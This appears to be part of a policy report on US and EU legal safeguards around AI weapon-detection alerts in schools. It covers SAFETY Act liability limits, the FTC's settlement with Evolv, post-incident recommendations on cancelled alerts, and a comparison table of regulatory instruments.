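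### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act, a 2002 US law, encourages companies to develop anti-terrorism technology by limiting their liability if it fails. The Kansas City Defender reports that Omnilert and Evolv, which makes AI-assisted walk-through scanners, received SAFETY Act designation from the Department of Homeland Security in 2025. Designation caps a company's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. Certification, a higher level, gives the company a further defence against product claims.

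The Act's legal protection applies only to claims arising from an act of terrorism, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an attack was one. There was no attack at Kenwood, so Omnilert would have great difficulty using the Act against claims by the four students. The protection is therefore narrower than critics suggest when they object that a counterterrorism law now covers the surveillance of children waiting for rides home. But they have a point about how vendors use designation in marketing, because a school board could easily mistake it for proof that the system is safe for students.

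The Act could limit a vendor's liability for missing a gun, because its definition of terrorism doesn't require a political motive and so might include a mass shooting at a school. The vendor's liability for a false alert would still have no ceiling. This weakens the vendor's reason for forwarding every doubtful picture, but probably only slightly, since the vendor can't know beforehand what the Secretary will decide, and a missed gun would still ruin its reputation.

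### The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers. In November 2024 it accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and that the scanners flagged ordinary items such as laptops and binders.

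Evolv settled, and the order bars it from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms or testing. The order also required the company to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The right to cancel is especially useful because a district that discovers a product's weaknesses after signing a four-year contract may otherwise keep using it to avoid wasting the money.

The case is a warning to vendors of gun-detecting cameras to have evidence for their accuracy claims. It has limited relevance to cancelled alerts, because a company that is honest about its high rate of false alarms deceives nobody. The FTC might have a stronger case if a vendor promised, without supporting data, that its human reviewers prevent needless police responses.

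The agency may also be reluctant to bring such cases. At a Baltimore City Council hearing in January 2026, Councilman Mark Conway said that federal enforcement agencies "have been hollowed out" and that cities had to assess complex AI systems without the necessary tools. The city's schools had a $5.5 million budget for Evolv's scanners. A state consumer-protection office could bring a similar case under state law.

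### Fewer recipients or a check by dispatchers?

After Kenwood, the inspector general recommended training, a common app and a review of how many people receive alerts. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law went much further in the recommendations it published with the students' lawsuit in November 2026. It wants school officials to confirm that the evidence shows a firearm before they use an alert to summon police. It also wants cancellations to enter the dispatch system automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to be told when a call began with an AI alert. Districts would test for racial bias before buying, involve families in the decision, and publish errors and outcomes.

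The inspector general's approach is cheap and quick. The school district can carry out most of it without waiting for the police or a software company. If the Kenwood principal had never received the alert, the resource officer would not have heard about it from the principal. But a shorter list of alert recipients leaves fewer people to notice a real gun when the reviewer is away from the phone. Training will also miss a substitute administrator who starts the week after it.

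The Lawyers' Committee's approach doesn't depend on everyone remembering the rule, but it requires the school, the vendor and the police, including local precincts, to connect their systems. That may take years in a county with old dispatch software.

To compare them roughly, suppose a district cancels 970 alerts a year, fifteen people receive each one, and each recipient has a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it to the police. The real chance is probably much lower, but a lower figure would affect every row equally.

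| Measures in place | Cancelled alerts leading to a police response each year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14.6 |
| Three recipients instead of fifteen | 2.9 |
| Dispatch check that catches 95 percent | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.15, or about one every seven years |

The dispatch check does better than the shorter list only if it catches more than 80 percent of these reports, and it might not if precincts often bypass it. Districts should therefore shorten the list immediately and build the check as soon as they can.

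Because the Committee's verification rule requires school officials to confirm a firearm before they call, they can't summon anybody when a blurred picture might show a rifle and the person has walked out of view. The response ladder handles that case better because it lets officers wait nearby. The Committee's view that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search is easier to accept. If a trained reviewer sees a rifle clearly, the officer is relying on the picture and the reviewer's judgment, not on the alert alone.

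The Committee also supports a proposed federal AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to assess the civil rights risks of their systems. This requirement might have made Omnilert examine how false alerts could harm students before selling its software. The bill covers private companies, so it would not govern how schools or police departments handle cancelled alerts.

### The case for not using these systems

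Some critics think schools should not buy gun detection at all. The Public Justice Center (2025), a Maryland legal advocacy group, wants Baltimore County to spend less on surveillance and more on teaching social and emotional skills and on restorative practices, which try to repair the harm from a conflict instead of only punishing it. It points out that Black students make up 39 percent of the county's students but receive 62 percent of suspensions, and that police in the schools arrest them at 2.7 times the rate of white students. Even if a detector made the same number of mistakes with every group, its false alerts would go to schools and police that already suspend and arrest Black students at higher rates.

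Lawrence Grandpre of the Baltimore think tank Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle argues that trusted adults who aren't police can learn about a bullied student before that student brings a gun. This could help even when the weapon is hidden, which the camera software does not detect. It offers less protection against an attacker nobody at the school knows.

There is little evidence that weapon detection systems make schools safer. The Maryland Center for School Safety found no definitive research showing that they reduce incidents. In its survey, seven Maryland school systems said their equipment had made schools safer, and some mentioned a "huge deterrent effect". But the survey also covered metal detectors, which students walk through every morning. Software running unseen on an ordinary camera is less likely to deter people.

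Cost is a weaker objection than it sounds. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring. One Maryland school system told the Maryland Center for School Safety that a full-time employee costs an average of $82,000, so the same money would pay for about seven people for 165 schools. Seven counsellors would help some students but could not provide Grandpre's network of trusted adults across the county.

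The stronger objection is that a false alert can get a student killed, and how serious that risk is depends on the safeguards. A district with a reviewer on duty and police who check an alert's status can reasonably decide that earlier warning of a visible gun is worth having. A district without these safeguards takes a much greater risk for an uncertain benefit and should not connect the software to the police. If a district can staff the review for only part of the day, it should switch the alerts off when no reviewer is on duty.

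### Which safeguard each instrument requires

| Instrument | Legal force | Check by a person | Cancellation | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 for listed uses | People must be able to reject the output; two must confirm a biometric match, with exceptions for police | No explicit duty to tell earlier recipients | Logs for at least six months |
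| Maryland's 2025 study law | Binding on the Maryland Center for School Safety only | None | None | Study of efficacy, bias and risk management |
| Maryland's 2026 school AI law | Binding on school systems | None for weapon alerts | None | AI policy, coordinator and purchasing rules |
| Virginia's plate-reader law | Binding on Virginia police | Officer confirms the match or finds independent grounds | None before a stop | An alert alone is not reasonable suspicion |
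| ATN-01 | Voluntary | Not required before the call to police | Operator calls the dispatch centre to cancel | Standard wording for each group of alerts |
| School–police agreement | Depends on its terms | If the parties include it | If the parties include it | Duties of resource officers |
| Vendor contract | Binding on the vendor and the buyer | If the buyer asks for it | If the buyer asks for it | Testing, logs and a right to leave |
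| SAFETY Act | Applies to vendors that obtain designation | None | None | Required insurance |
| FTC order on Evolv | Binding on Evolv | None | None | Evidence for accuracy claims |
| Inspector general's recommendations | Advice that the district agreed to adopt | No new check | One app for all recipients | Training and a review of who receives alerts |
| Lawyers' Committee's recommendations | Advice | School official confirms a firearm before summoning police | Automatic entry in the dispatch system, a status check, and agreement before an override | Source label, separate grounds for each stop and public reporting |
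| AI Civil Rights Act | Proposed; private companies only | None for schools or police | None for schools or police | Assessment of civil rights risks |
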